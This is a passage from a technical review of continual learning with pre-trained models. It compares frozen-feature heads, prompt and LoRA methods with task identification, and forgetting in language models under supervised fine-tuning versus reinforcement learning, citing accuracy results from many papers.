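A large λ prevents this by adding the same amount to every eigenvalue. RanPAC chooses λ by trying values from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁸ on a small part of the training data, which can produce a poor choice when each task has few images. On the car models, its accuracy was 71.4% when classes arrived ten at a time and 58.0% when they arrived five at a time. LoRanPAC, which discards the weakest directions before solving, scored 74.4% and 74.2% in the same settings. When classes arrived one at a time, RanPAC's accuracy fell to about 36% on two datasets and varied greatly between runs, while LoRanPAC's lowest score on any of the eight datasets was 60.8%.

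Because LoRanPAC discards directions after every task, it no longer matches joint training exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that its error stays small if the discarded eigenvalues are tiny compared with those it keeps and the labels are close to a linear function of the random features. In practice, the order and size of tasks hardly affect accuracy, which is 88.2% on CIFAR-100 whether five, ten or twenty classes arrive at a time. Some of LoRanPAC's advantage over RanPAC comes from using 100,000 random features instead of 10,000, which its faster algorithm makes practical.

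The same experiments cast doubt on one of RanPAC's comparisons. McDonnell and colleagues report that their full method beats a linear head trained jointly on all the data, which scored 51.7% on the car models. Peng and colleagues' joint linear head scored 74.1% on a similar backbone. The lower score is probably due to how that head was trained rather than a limit of linear heads.

### Simple baselines against more elaborate methods

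Frozen features became a serious position largely because very simple methods could match or beat complicated ones. Janson and colleagues compared class means with L2P, which trains a pool of prompts for the same backbone. On CIFAR-100, class means scored 83.7%, about the same as L2P (83.8%) and slightly better than ordinary replay with 50 stored images per class (82.5%). Class means scored five points higher than L2P on CORe50, a domain-incremental test with household objects filmed in different surroundings, but six points lower on ImageNet-R.

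*Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (Zhou, Cai et al., 2023) named the class-mean method SimpleCIL and tested it on seven datasets. Its final accuracy on the bird species dataset was 86.7%, against 66.5% for DualPrompt, another prompt method, and 14.0% for sequential fine-tuning. But LAE, a more recent method that trains added parameters, beat SimpleCIL by six points on CIFAR-100 and nearly nine on ImageNet-R. The class-mean score therefore shows how much of a method's accuracy comes from the backbone, and some methods improve on that score.

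Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, removed pre-training as well. Their method, RanDumb, applies a fixed random transformation to the raw pixels and then classifies using class means, with distances scaled by the spread. It sees each image once and stores none. On CIFAR-100 with one class at a time, it reached 28.6% accuracy, compared with 19.7% for a method that continually trains a deep network. So the deep network's learned features were worse than random ones. This is evidence against learning features from a stream under tight restrictions, but a learner with more passes or more stored data might do better.

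Prabhu and colleagues also say that RanDumb closes 70–90% of the gap to joint training, but they calculate this by dividing RanDumb's accuracy by that of joint training. On CIFAR-100, RanDumb scored 28.6% and joint training with a single pass scored 33.0%, which gives 87%. The trained network scored 19.7%, so RanDumb closes 67% of the gap between that network and joint training.

When they replaced the random transformation with a frozen pre-trained transformer and added one class at a time, the accuracy of most prompt methods collapsed, while the linear head scored 86.8% on CIFAR-100 and 88.5% on the bird dataset. They suspect that prompts trained to separate just two classes capture little that is useful for later ones. Single-class tasks are an extreme test that favors a head built from running sums, so the size of its lead is weaker evidence about tasks with ten or twenty classes. *Achieving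 Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) concludes more generally that a foundation model can improve any method but does not fix one that forgets.

### Tasks far from the pre-training data

The main objection to freezing is that it limits what the model can learn. A head can only use information that the features contain, and a backbone trained on everyday photographs may discard details that matter for a different kind of image. *CIFNet* (2025) defends frozen backbones because they prevent feature drift, but acknowledges that performance may suffer when the new images differ strongly from the pre-training data.

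Panos and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy with EfficientNet-B0, a network of about four million parameters pre-trained on ImageNet. The table gives final accuracy in per cent with an LDA head. The third column gives results with the backbone adapted to the first task only, and the last column gives results with it adapted to all the classes at once.

| Dataset | Never adapted | Adapted to the first task | Adapted to all the data |
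|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 68.2 | 73.8 | 78.2 |
| Car models | 43.3 | 55.9 | 67.3 |
| House numbers | 39.9 | 75.9 | 93.1 |
| Position of a simple shape | 20.6 | 76.9 | 98.5 |

The frozen backbone loses 10 points on CIFAR-100, but 53 on recognizing house numbers and 78 on predicting the position of a shape. Class labels for photographs rarely depend on where an object is, so it makes sense that the network learned to ignore position during pre-training.

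A larger frozen backbone, which may have richer features, outperformed a small adapted network on some datasets but not others. Using 50 images per class, Panos and colleagues compared the small network, adapted to the first task, with a frozen ConvNeXt of 348 million parameters that had seen far more pre-training data. The large frozen network scored much higher on CIFAR-100 (87.1% to 70.9%) and on photographs of plants and animals (72.6% to 58.8%), but lower on house numbers (43.6% to 51.3%) and shape positions (13.6% to 35.7%). Scale therefore helped most where the images already resembled the pre-training data. They also found that the distance between a new dataset and ImageNet, measured in the frozen features, roughly predicts how much adaptation will help, so a developer can measure it before deciding whether to adapt the network.

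Another reply is that simple heads leave much of the information in the frozen features unused. *TAP* (2026) models the spread of each class separately. Because these estimates are unreliable with few images, it stabilizes them with statistics shared by all classes. It then combines the result with information from text descriptions of the classes. Better heads like this can narrow the gap, as the ridge head did for car models, but they cannot recover details missing from the backbone's features.

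### Adapting the backbone once

The most successful reply is the compromise in the third column of Panos and colleagues' table. They train the backbone on the first task with a temporary head, then discard the head and freeze the backbone permanently. An LDA head built from running sums handles all the classes, including those in the first task. Their usual version trains only about 20,500 parameters, which rescale and shift the network's internal signals. For shape positions, training the whole backbone on the first task worked better and raised accuracy from 76.9% to 91.5%.

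Stopping after one task matters because the running sums are computed from the backbone's features. If the backbone changes later, the old sums no longer match its features, and recomputing them requires the old images. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of tasks used for adaptation on CIFAR-100 and found that one worked best. They also join the adapted features to the original ones, so the model keeps general features that adapting to the first task would have overwritten.

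RanPAC includes the same step, which raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 77.5% on the car models and from 71.8% to 77.9% on ImageNet-R. Both results are still about nine points below joint fine-tuning.

Adapting the model to the first task can help even if that task is not typical of the rest. Panos and colleagues tried first tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes drawn only from aquatic animals, only from household devices and furniture, or only from vehicles. Final accuracy was between 66.1% and 67.9%, compared with 57.4% without adaptation. But the first task may need to be reasonably large. In Prabhu and colleagues' tests, where it had only two classes, a stabilised version of RanPAC with first-task adaptation scored 57.3% on the car models, while RanDumb, without adaptation, scored 67.1%. The methods also differ in other ways, so adaptation may not fully explain the gap.

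Results from 2026 differ on how safe it is to adapt the backbone only once. *Partition-Invariant Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Closed-Form Aggregation of Sufficient Statistics* (2026) studies data spread over several devices, which can share running sums instead of images. It compares a frozen backbone, one adapted once and one adapted on every task, and finds that adapting once gives nearly all of the benefit. But *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) reports that a model adapted to the first task scored 90.6% when CIFAR images were split into ten tasks and 3.4% when they were split into twenty. The paper attributes the drop to the smaller first task, which leaves the features varying in too few directions to represent later classes.

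Adapting once probably does not cause that collapse in general. LoRanPAC with first-task adaptation scored 90.8% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks and 89.7% with twenty. The model that collapsed used CLIP's features and solved for the head differently, and a score as low as 3.4% could also come from numerical problems.

### When freezing shared weights reduces forgetting

A backbone that is adapted once and then frozen keeps the weights it learned from an earlier task. In *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, He, Bai and Yang (2026) ask when freezing these weights causes less forgetting than continuing to train them. In their linear model, the correct outputs for each task depend on shared weights u and task-specific weights q. Frozen training keeps u from the previous task and trains only q, while "initialized training" continues to update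 both.

Their theorem covers two tasks, in the case where q has more weights than the second task has examples. Frozen training forgets less on average if

γ₁‖u₁‖² + γ₂‖u₂‖² + r‖q₂ − q₁‖² + γ₃δ² + (noise terms) < ‖q₁‖².

The subscripts mark the true weights for tasks 1 and 2, and δ is the distance between u₁ and u₂. The γ coefficients depend on the numbers of weights and examples. The factor r is 1 minus the ratio of task 1's examples to the total number of weights. Subtracting the paper's two formulas for forgetting gives a coefficient of 1/r on ‖q₂ − q₁‖², so the r in the published condition is a mistake. Because r is below 1, the published condition is too easy to satisfy.

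He and colleagues conclude that frozen training is better when tasks are close together. Closeness helps, but the theorem requires more than that. Take 100 shared weights, 100 task-specific ones, 50 examples per task and no noise. With the corrected coefficient, the condition becomes

‖u₁‖² + 4.08‖u₂‖² + 1.33‖q₂ − q₁‖² + 0.03δ² < ‖q₁‖².

If the two tasks are identical and u and q have equal length, the left side is about five times the right, so frozen training forgets more. The 50 examples are too few to determine 200 weights, so the shared weights are inaccurate and training distorts q to compensate. Continued training instead uses the second task to improve the shared weights. Good pre-training might remove this disadvantage by making the shared weights accurate from the start, but the theorem does not include pre-training.

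Freezing part of the network made only a small difference in their ResNet experiments. It reduced forgetting from 24.8 to 24.0 points on CIFAR-100 and from 23.3 to 21.1 on CIFAR-10. When they corrupted bird images to make the tasks less alike, freezing slightly increased forgetting, from 23.2 to 24.0. Partly frozen networks also learned new tasks less well, with 57.4% accuracy on each new CIFAR-100 task, compared with 60.7% without freezing. Forgetting stayed above 20 points in all of these networks, so freezing part of a network reduces it far less than freezing the features and computing the head exactly.

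### Later tasks from a different distribution

Adapting the model only on the first task assumes that later tasks contain at least the same kind of image. Panos and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unsuitable if, for example, the first task contains natural photographs and the next contains pictures of numbers. RanPAC's results on DomainNet, whose tasks range from photographs to sketches, are consistent with this. Adapting to the first domain raised accuracy only from 64.7% to 66.6%, while the random projection had added more than ten percentage points.

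*Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) tests a sharper change, from 60 classes of general photographs to bird species with five images each. The best result, 38.6%, came from a method that kept updating the backbone selectively, and methods that froze it after the first task did substantially worse. But the backbone was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on those 60 classes, so its features were much narrower than those of a large pre-trained model.

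*Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* (2026) provides a closer test of pre-trained features. Its method keeps the backbone frozen, stores one feature per class and domain, and trains a small component to compare new images with the stored features. Over a sequence of visual domains, no earlier domain lost more than 2.4 points of accuracy, and accuracy on photographs rose by 10.5 points. The strongest competitor, which retrains the backbone, did better only on quick line drawings, but by enough to put it ahead overall. Adding a small trainable adapter to the frozen backbone lowered average accuracy from 69.5% to 68.8%, even when the researchers recomputed the stored features after every task, and accuracy fell most on the drawings. The paper's explanation is that an adapter cannot create visual detail that the frozen layers never extracted.

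## The view that tasks need separate parameters and explicit identification

An adapter can improve a frozen backbone's features, but if every task trains the same adapter, later tasks can overwrite what it learned from earlier ones. One way to prevent this is to give each task its own small set of parameters and freeze them when training on that task ends. Learning to recognize cars then cannot overwrite what the system learned about birds, because the two tasks share no trainable weights.

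Unless the system is given the task's identity, it has to select the right parameters for each test image, and mistakes can greatly reduce accuracy. HAT, which protects each task's part of the network, lost about half its accuracy on CIFAR-100 when it was not given the task's identity. Supporters of separate parameters therefore see task identification as the main remaining problem.

### How prompts, adapters and LoRA change a frozen transformer

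A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. An extra "class token" collects information from the others, and its final vector serves as the image's features. In each layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with all the keys, converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using these weights.

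Prompt tuning adds a few trained vectors to a layer's input, as if the image had extra patches. Prefix tuning adds trained vectors only to the keys and values, which leaves the length of the output unchanged and makes it easy to use in several layers. Wang and colleagues write its effect on a layer's output h′ as

h′ ← (1 − λ)h′ + λ softmax(h W_Q p_Kᵀ) p_V.

Here h is the layer's input, W_Q is the frozen matrix that produces the queries, and p_K and p_V are the trained keys and values. λ is the share of a token's attention that goes to the prompt. If λ is 0.1, the new output is 90% of the old one plus 10% of a mixture of the trained values. The prompt therefore has little effect on the output when λ is small.

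An adapter is a small network attached to a layer. It compresses the layer's 768 features to perhaps 10 numbers, applies a nonlinear function f, expands the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to the layer's output:

h′ ← h′ + f(h W_down) W_up.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) omits the nonlinear function and changes one of the backbone's weight matrices from W to W + W_down W_up. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while two factors of rank 10 have 15,360 in total, or 2.6% as many. Because the original matrix stays intact, the system can add one task's update for one image and another's for the next.

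### Choosing among stored prompts

The system has to choose a prompt before it can use one, so most methods base the choice on the frozen backbone's ordinary features, q(x). *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (2021) introduced L2P, which gives every prompt a trained vector, also called a key, and selects the prompts whose keys are most similar to q(x). The paper argues for a pool of prompts partly because similar tasks can share them, and partly because a single prompt trained on every task forgets severely. Later methods changed what the system stores and how it chooses:

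| Method | Stored prompts | Choice at test time |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | One pool, open to all tasks | The few prompts whose keys best match q(x) |
| DualPrompt | Shared prompts in some layers, task-specific prompts in others | The task whose key best matches q(x) |
| S-Prompt | Task-specific prompts only, with a separate head for each task | The task with the nearest stored centroid |
| CODA-Prompt | One pool | A sum of all the prompts, weighted by how well their keys match q(x) |

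Of these, only S-Prompt keeps the tasks' parameters fully separate. *PROL* (2025) points out that in L2P, training on a later task can change any prompt in the pool, including one that was ideal for an earlier task. Systems that instead keep adding prompts become larger and slower.

The survey *Continual Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (2024) calls retrieving the right prompt the core problem for these methods, which often retrieve the wrong one. *A Unified Continual Learning Framework with General Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) found that after ten tasks on ImageNet-R, a dataset of cartoons and other renditions, DualPrompt chose the right task's prompt less than half the time.

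### HiDe-Prompt

Wang and colleagues designed HiDe-Prompt around the three quantities in their theorems: within-task prediction, task identification and task-adaptive prediction. For each new task, the system goes through four steps:

1. It freezes the earlier prompts, copies the latest one and trains the copy on the new task. During training it uses a weighted combination of the new prompt and all the earlier ones, so that the new task can build on them.
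2. For every new class, it stores the mean and covariance of the features, once without any prompt and once with the new prompt.
3. It draws artificial features from the Gaussians without prompts, for all classes so far, and trains an identification layer to predict the task.
4. It draws artificial features from the Gaussians with prompts and trains the final head to choose among all the classes.

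At test time, each image passes through the backbone twice, first without a prompt and then with the prompt for the predicted task.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to replay with artificial features instead of stored images. The old Gaussians stay valid because neither the backbone nor the old prompts change. DualPrompt, by contrast, freezes each task's key after learning the task, so it cannot adjust the key when a similar task arrives.

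Since each prompt trains on one task's images, classes from different tasks could still end up with similar features. HiDe-Prompt discourages this with a contrastive term in the prompt's loss. For a new image with features h and an old class with mean μ_c, training tries to reduce

log [exp(h·μ_c/τ) / (Σ_h′ exp(h·h′/τ) + Σ_c′ exp(h·μ_c′/τ))],

averaged over the old classes. The first sum in the denominator runs over features from the current task and the second over the old classes' means, while τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Training can reduce the expression by moving h away from the old class or towards other features from the current task.

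Those other features include ones from different classes in the same task, which may be why the term worsens within-task prediction. In a test with self-supervised pre-training, strengthening the term lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 71.5% in a version with only the trained prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this fall to the prompts picking up information about other tasks. In the full system, strengthening the term raised accuracy from 90.2% to 93.4%.

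The table shows what each part adds on CIFAR-100, split into ten class-incremental tasks. Both backbones were pre-trained on ImageNet21k, one with the self-supervised method iBOT and the other with labels. The figures are final average accuracy in per cent.

| Version | Self-supervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain task-specific prompts | 73.05 | 85.11 |
| Prompts that build on earlier ones (step 1) | 78.86 | 87.86 |
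| Step 1 and the identification layer | 80.77 | 88.05 |
| Step 1 and the retrained final head | 84.23 | 89.85 |
| Step 1 and both | 90.21 | 92.50 |
| Step 1, both and the contrastive term | 93.02 | 92.61 |

With self-supervised pre-training, the identification layer adds 1.9 points without retraining the final head and 6.0 points with it. On ImageNet-R, the corresponding gains are 0.03 and 10.4 points. This is probably because the retrained head is trained on features made with the correct prompts, so it benefits when the identification layer supplies the correct prompt. Without retraining, the head is biased towards recent classes whichever prompt the system chooses.

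The plain design scored 12 points lower with self-supervised pre-training than with supervised pre-training, but the full system did equally well with both. Most of the apparent weakness of the self-supervised features therefore came from how the plain design used them.

### Right answers from the wrong prompt

Wang and colleagues' system, which used self-supervised pre-training, chose the right prompt less than 40% of the time but was still fairly accurate. This is some evidence against the view that identification is essential. If the plain self-supervised design in the table chose prompts equally badly, it classified at least a third of all the images correctly while using the wrong prompt.

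The explanation is the classification head. S-Prompt's original design has a separate head for each task, so a wrong guess about the task guarantees a wrong class. Wang and colleagues also tested a version with one head for all classes, which did much better. With a single head, the model can still classify a picture of a bicycle correctly when it uses the prompt for a task about fish.

This works only if the wrong prompt leaves the features mostly unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that the backbone's features with and without prompts were more alike under self-supervised pre-training. *A Unified Continual Learning Framework with General Parameter-Efficient Tuning* reports that DualPrompt's task-specific prompts become similar from the second task on, which would make choosing the wrong one matter less.

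Explicit identification is therefore useful but not essential, because a single head can identify the task implicitly. Even HiDe-Prompt relies on the head to correct wrong task guesses. Training its identification layer raised the share of correct guesses to at most 67.74%, while the full system's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was above 91% with all five pre-trained models tested.

*Consistent Prompting for Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2024) deliberately uses this tolerance. During training, its method pairs images with randomly chosen prompts so that the head learns to give the right class even when the prompt is wrong. With ten tasks, the newest prompt would be used in only a tenth of the training, so the method adds an auxiliary classifier to train that prompt further.

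### HiDe-PET and stronger task-specific parameters

Choosing the wrong parameters should do more harm when they change the features more. Wang and colleagues found that prompts adapt less well to each task than LoRA or adapters do, and are therefore less sensitive to identification errors. HiDe-PET, their 2024 extension of HiDe-Prompt, works with all of these techniques and adds shared parameters, mainly to improve identification.

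Forgetting could also affect the shared parameters, since every task updates them. Wang and colleagues limit this by using a high learning rate on the first task and a low one afterwards. On the car models, the LoRA version identified 71.9% of tasks correctly, compared with 70.9% when the shared parameters were frozen after the first task, so most of the benefit again came from adapting them once. HiDe-PET also stores several typical feature vectors per class, with added noise, instead of a single Gaussian, and it drops the contrastive term. For sequences with larger changes, an optional module adds new parameters only when the incoming data differ from all earlier data, and otherwise updates the closest existing set.

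With supervised pre-training, the prefix, LoRA and adapter versions all scored about 91% on CIFAR-100. The differences were larger on bird species with self-supervised iBOT features, where LoRA scored 76.1%, adapters 75.2% and prefixes 70.7%.

In the ablation on car models, with LoRA and supervised pre-training, retraining the final head again improved accuracy the most. Task-specific parameters alone gave 45.4% accuracy, and letting them build on those of earlier tasks gave 48.0%. Adding task identification to the second version raised accuracy to 49.6%, while adding the retrained head instead raised it to 63.3%. Adding both raised it to 69.7%.

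These results don't show a clear advantage over a single set of features. HiDe-PET's best score with supervised pre-training was 71.0% on car models, while RanPAC, which adapts the backbone once and then uses a ridge regression head, scored 77.5%. On ImageNet-R, HiDe-PET was slightly ahead, at 79.3% to 77.9%. The papers used different training settings, so small differences mean little, but RanPAC is competitive without identifying tasks.

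### Scoring tasks by likelihood ratio

A more direct way to improve identification is to change what each task's detector tests for. Ordinary out-of-distribution detection tests whether an image looks typical of a task. In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) instead test whether it looks more typical of that task than of the others.

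Suppose a feature averages 0 in every task, but has a standard deviation of 1 in task A and only 0.1 in the other tasks. A value of 0 is the most typical for task A, yet its density is ten times higher in the other tasks. A value of 1 is less typical of A but almost certainly comes from it, because the other tasks hardly ever produce it. The likelihood ratio, p_A(x)/p_others(x), is correctly low at 0 and high at 1.

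Lin and colleagues call their method TPL. It keeps a pre-trained transformer frozen and trains adapters, which HAT's masks protect from later tasks. For each task t, it then calculates

S_t(x) = log[exp(β₁ m_t(x)) + exp(β₂/D_t(x) + d_t(x))].

The second exponential contains the estimate of the likelihood ratio. D_t is the distance from the image's features to the nearest class mean in task t, scaled by the spread of the features, and d_t is the distance to the nearest stored examples from other tasks. The estimate is therefore high for an image that is close to task t and far from the other tasks. The other term, m_t, is the highest score that task t's own classifier gives to any of its classes. The constants β₁ and β₂ put the terms on similar scales. The result is high if either exponential is large.

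TPL turns the scores into probabilities by dividing them by 0.05 and applying a softmax. If two tasks score 1.2 and 1.1, the first gets a probability of 88%. TPL then multiplies each task's probability by the within-task probability of each of its classes and picks the class with the highest product.

Lin and colleagues justify the ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that no other test detects more members of a task at the same rate of false alarms. But the lemma assumes that the densities are known exactly, while TPL replaces them with distances, so only experiments can show how well it works. Final accuracy, averaged over five task sequences, was 63.4% with HAT alone, 71.3% with the likelihood ratio and 76.2% with the full score. Training on all the tasks together gave 81.3%. TPL needs stored examples, but halving their number lowered its accuracy only to 75.6%.

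The same study has some of the best evidence that identification matters. Lin and colleagues combined HAT with 20 detection methods and found that class-incremental accuracy rose linearly with detection performance. Accuracy when the task was given stayed about the same, so better within-task prediction can't explain the rise.

TPL also performed well compared with other methods without pre-training, but its average accuracy was only 57.5%. HAT protects earlier tasks with or without pre-training, so pre-training probably helped mainly by providing better features for telling tasks and classes apart.

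### How much better identification could add

Two papers from late 2026 measure how many errors would disappear if the system knew the task. *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a LoRA update and a head for each task, and added all the updates to one backbone. Telling the model the task at test time corrected about 80% of its errors across five datasets.

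Xu and colleagues found that images from other tasks often contain features that were rare in a head's training data, and that those features tend to raise that head's scores. They found this a better explanation than separately trained heads producing scores on different scales, since standardising each head's scores changed accuracy by less than a point.

Their remedy, FDC, requires no further training. It halves the influence of feature directions that a task rarely uses, then adjusts the task's score based on how well the image fits the task as a whole and how close the image is to one of the task's classes. Xu and colleagues applied FDC to eight existing methods on five datasets. Accuracy rose in all 40 cases, by 4.39 points on average.

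In *The Geometry Is the Memory*, Heidari, Veasey and Tepper (2026) kept each task's LoRA separate. Their system, ContLoRA, uses Gaussians of the frozen features to estimate how likely each task is, mixes the LoRA updates of the three likeliest tasks, and classifies with a ridge regression head. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, its accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 96.9% when the researchers supplied the right task's update. On ImageNet-R, the figures were 73.3% and 86.2%.

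Both papers' comparisons overstate what better identification could achieve, because part of the gap reflects information that no class-incremental model receives. Knowing the task rules out most of the wrong classes, which would help even a model that had forgotten nothing. In Heidari and colleagues' tests, a model trained on all of CIFAR-100 at once scored 92.9%, four points lower than ContLoRA scored when given the right task.

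Better task identification doesn't always improve accuracy. On bird species, a new way of estimating task probabilities ranked the true task first for 89.7% of images, up from 77.1%, but accuracy did not change. The true task was already among the top three for 92.4% of images, so its update was usually in the mixture. Heidari and colleagues also found that some images are classified correctly with another task's update, as Wang and colleagues had found with prompts.

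### Sharing parameters or avoiding the choice

If the wrong parameters often work, choosing among them may not be worth the trouble. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) compared three ways of using prompts on CIFAR-100. Learned selection from ten prompts gave 82.1% accuracy, random selection gave 81.9%, and a single prompt gave 82.4% with a quarter of the trainable parameters. These differences are well within the variation between runs.

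This is strong evidence against learned selection in that setting, but the setting is unusual. The model sees each image once, the task boundaries are unmarked, and some classes appear in several tasks. The prompts therefore don't correspond to tasks, and the recurring classes act as a kind of replay.

A single shared prompt can do much worse when classes don't recur. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with CLIP on CIFAR-100, training one shared text prompt on ten tasks in turn gave 64.9% accuracy, less than the 68.4% that CLIP achieved without further training. Their method adds a separate prompt for every class. CLIP scores each class by comparing the image with a text that names the class, so each prompt can accompany its own class name, and the system never has to choose among the prompts.

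*Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that isolated prompts waste capacity because related tasks can't share them. Its method draws on a common pool of prompts and makes smaller updates to those that earlier tasks used most. The method scored 95.0% on CIFAR-100 and 79.0% on ImageNet-R, compared with 92.6% and 75.1% for HiDe-Prompt, which isolates its prompts. But NoRGa, which also isolates them, came within about half a point of the new method on CIFAR-100. The new method also gives each task its own component for selecting prompts, so its results support sharing prompts but aren't evidence against identifying tasks.

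Adapter methods also differ in whether they need to identify the task. *Semantic-Guided Dynamic Sparsification for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes TUNA, a 2025 method that runs each image through every task's adapter, picks the adapter with the most confident prediction, and combines that prediction with one from a merged adapter. Testing every adapter takes longer as tasks accumulate. *Dynamical Adapter Fusion* (2026) also trains an adapter for each task, but it uses a single global adapter at test time, so it doesn't need to identify the task.

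Heidari and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly. Their alternative to ContLoRA trains a separate LoRA update for each task and adds them all at test time. On CIFAR-100, forgetting was 5.2 points with ContLoRA and 12.9 with the summed updates. After all 20 tasks, accuracy on the first task was 85.7% with ContLoRA and 55.5% with the summed updates.

However, some of ContLoRA's advantage came from its ridge regression head. When both systems used a linear head trained on stored features, ContLoRA's separate updates scored higher on CIFAR-100 (86.5% vs. 84.6%), slightly lower on bird species, and lower on ImageNet-R (70.5% vs. 75.2%). With the linear head, ContLoRA ranked the right task first for 83% of CIFAR-100 images but only 47% of ImageNet-R images.

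## The view that further training still erases what a model knew

Sceptics argue that when further training updates all of a pre-trained model's weights, the model forgets both its earlier tasks and the general knowledge it gained in pre-training. On this view, pre-training gives a model a better start, but the advantage gradually disappears as the model trains on more tasks. Updating all the weights is the hardest case, and methods that freeze the backbone or give each task its own parameters avoid it.

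### Drift from pre-trained features

Boschini, Bonicelli and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer without Forgetting*, made this case for image classifiers. They pre-trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and then trained it on groups of CIFAR-100 classes in turn, with replay. As training went on, they compared each layer's features with the ones it had started with, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its common linear form,

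CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Each row of X contains an image's original features, and the same row of Y contains its current ones, with each feature's average subtracted from both. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the features have only rotated or changed in overall scale, and 0 if the original and current features are uncorrelated. If a layer has two equally strong, uncorrelated features and loses one of them, CKA falls to 0.71.

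In the pre-trained network, most layers stayed close to their starting features, but the last residual block changed considerably. In a randomly initialised network, every layer had changed greatly by the end of the first task. Boschini and colleagues also tested whether the pre-trained network could still recognise Tiny ImageNet classes, labelling each image by the images with the most similar features. Accuracy fell steadily as the network learned new tasks. They conclude that only the first task gets the full benefit of pre-training, because later tasks start from features that have already drifted.

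Drift alone doesn't prove this, because the last block has to change to separate new classes, and forgetting the old classes may not hurt accuracy on the new ones. Preventing the drift gives better evidence. Their method keeps a frozen copy of the pre-trained network and penalises the network in training when its features differ from the copy's. A trained mask selects which parts of the image have to match. With 500 stored images, this raised final class-incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 44.0% to 56.8%. With no stored images, the method reached 49.7%, against 9.5% for sequential fine-tuning from the same pre-trained weights.

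The gain from the penalty suggests that pre-trained networks lose useful features without it, though some of the gain may come from anchoring the network to any fixed reference. When Boschini and colleagues pre-trained on images of house numbers, which have little in common with CIFAR-100, the method still scored 56.2% with 2,000 stored images, compared with 52.3% for the replay method it builds on.

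Their results for unprotected fine-tuning are also much worse than those of Ramasesh and colleagues. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet was trained on 200 bird species, split into ten tasks, with about 30 images per species. Its forgetting measure was 51.0 points even when it was given the task identity, and its final accuracy was 36.8%, compared with 86.5% for joint training. So pre-trained weights do not guarantee low forgetting, even in task-incremental learning.

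### Language models trained on one task after another

Large language models have far more pre-training than these image classifiers, but they also lose skills during sequential fine-tuning. A common test is TRACE, a benchmark with a sequence of eight tasks, including classifying opinions in Chinese, summarising meetings, completing Python code, answering science questions and solving arithmetic problems (*Learning an Anchored Prompt Space for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Zheng, Cai and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on this sequence in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). Accuracy on a task sometimes fell to zero after the model learned another, then rose again during later training.

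The size of the loss varies widely. *TRACE* (2026), which introduces a method unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, fine-tuned models on mathematics, then medicine, then code. Across five models, average scores after sequential training ranged from 0.3 points above to 8.9 points below those after joint training. These gaps may also include failures to learn the later tasks.

Replay also worked well in *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), which trained a two-billion-parameter model to turn written requests into objectives for managing computing resources. The model forgot markedly without replay, but with it the forgetting score was at most 0.07 and performance was within 0.05 of joint training. The study tested only two task orders.

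### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

How much a language model forgets depends heavily on the source of the answers it trains on. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers written by people or another model. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the current version of the model generates the answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

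Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on three tasks: instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number. After training a model on one task, they measured its average loss in performance across the other two tasks, plus a mathematics test and two safety tests. The supervised training used correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

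| Model and training task | Supervised: gain on task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain on task | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
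| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning caused almost no forgetting, and in four of the six cases its gain came close to or exceeded that of supervised training. The two methods differed even more in conversation. Before training, Llama's answers beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality. After training on Countdown, they won none with supervised training and 42.0% with reinforcement learning.

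Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without GRPO's comparison between answers, also forgot little, though it learned less. Forgetting depended most on how recently the model had generated the answers it was trained on. Supervised training on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but forgetting was mild or absent when the model generated new answers at the start of every epoch.

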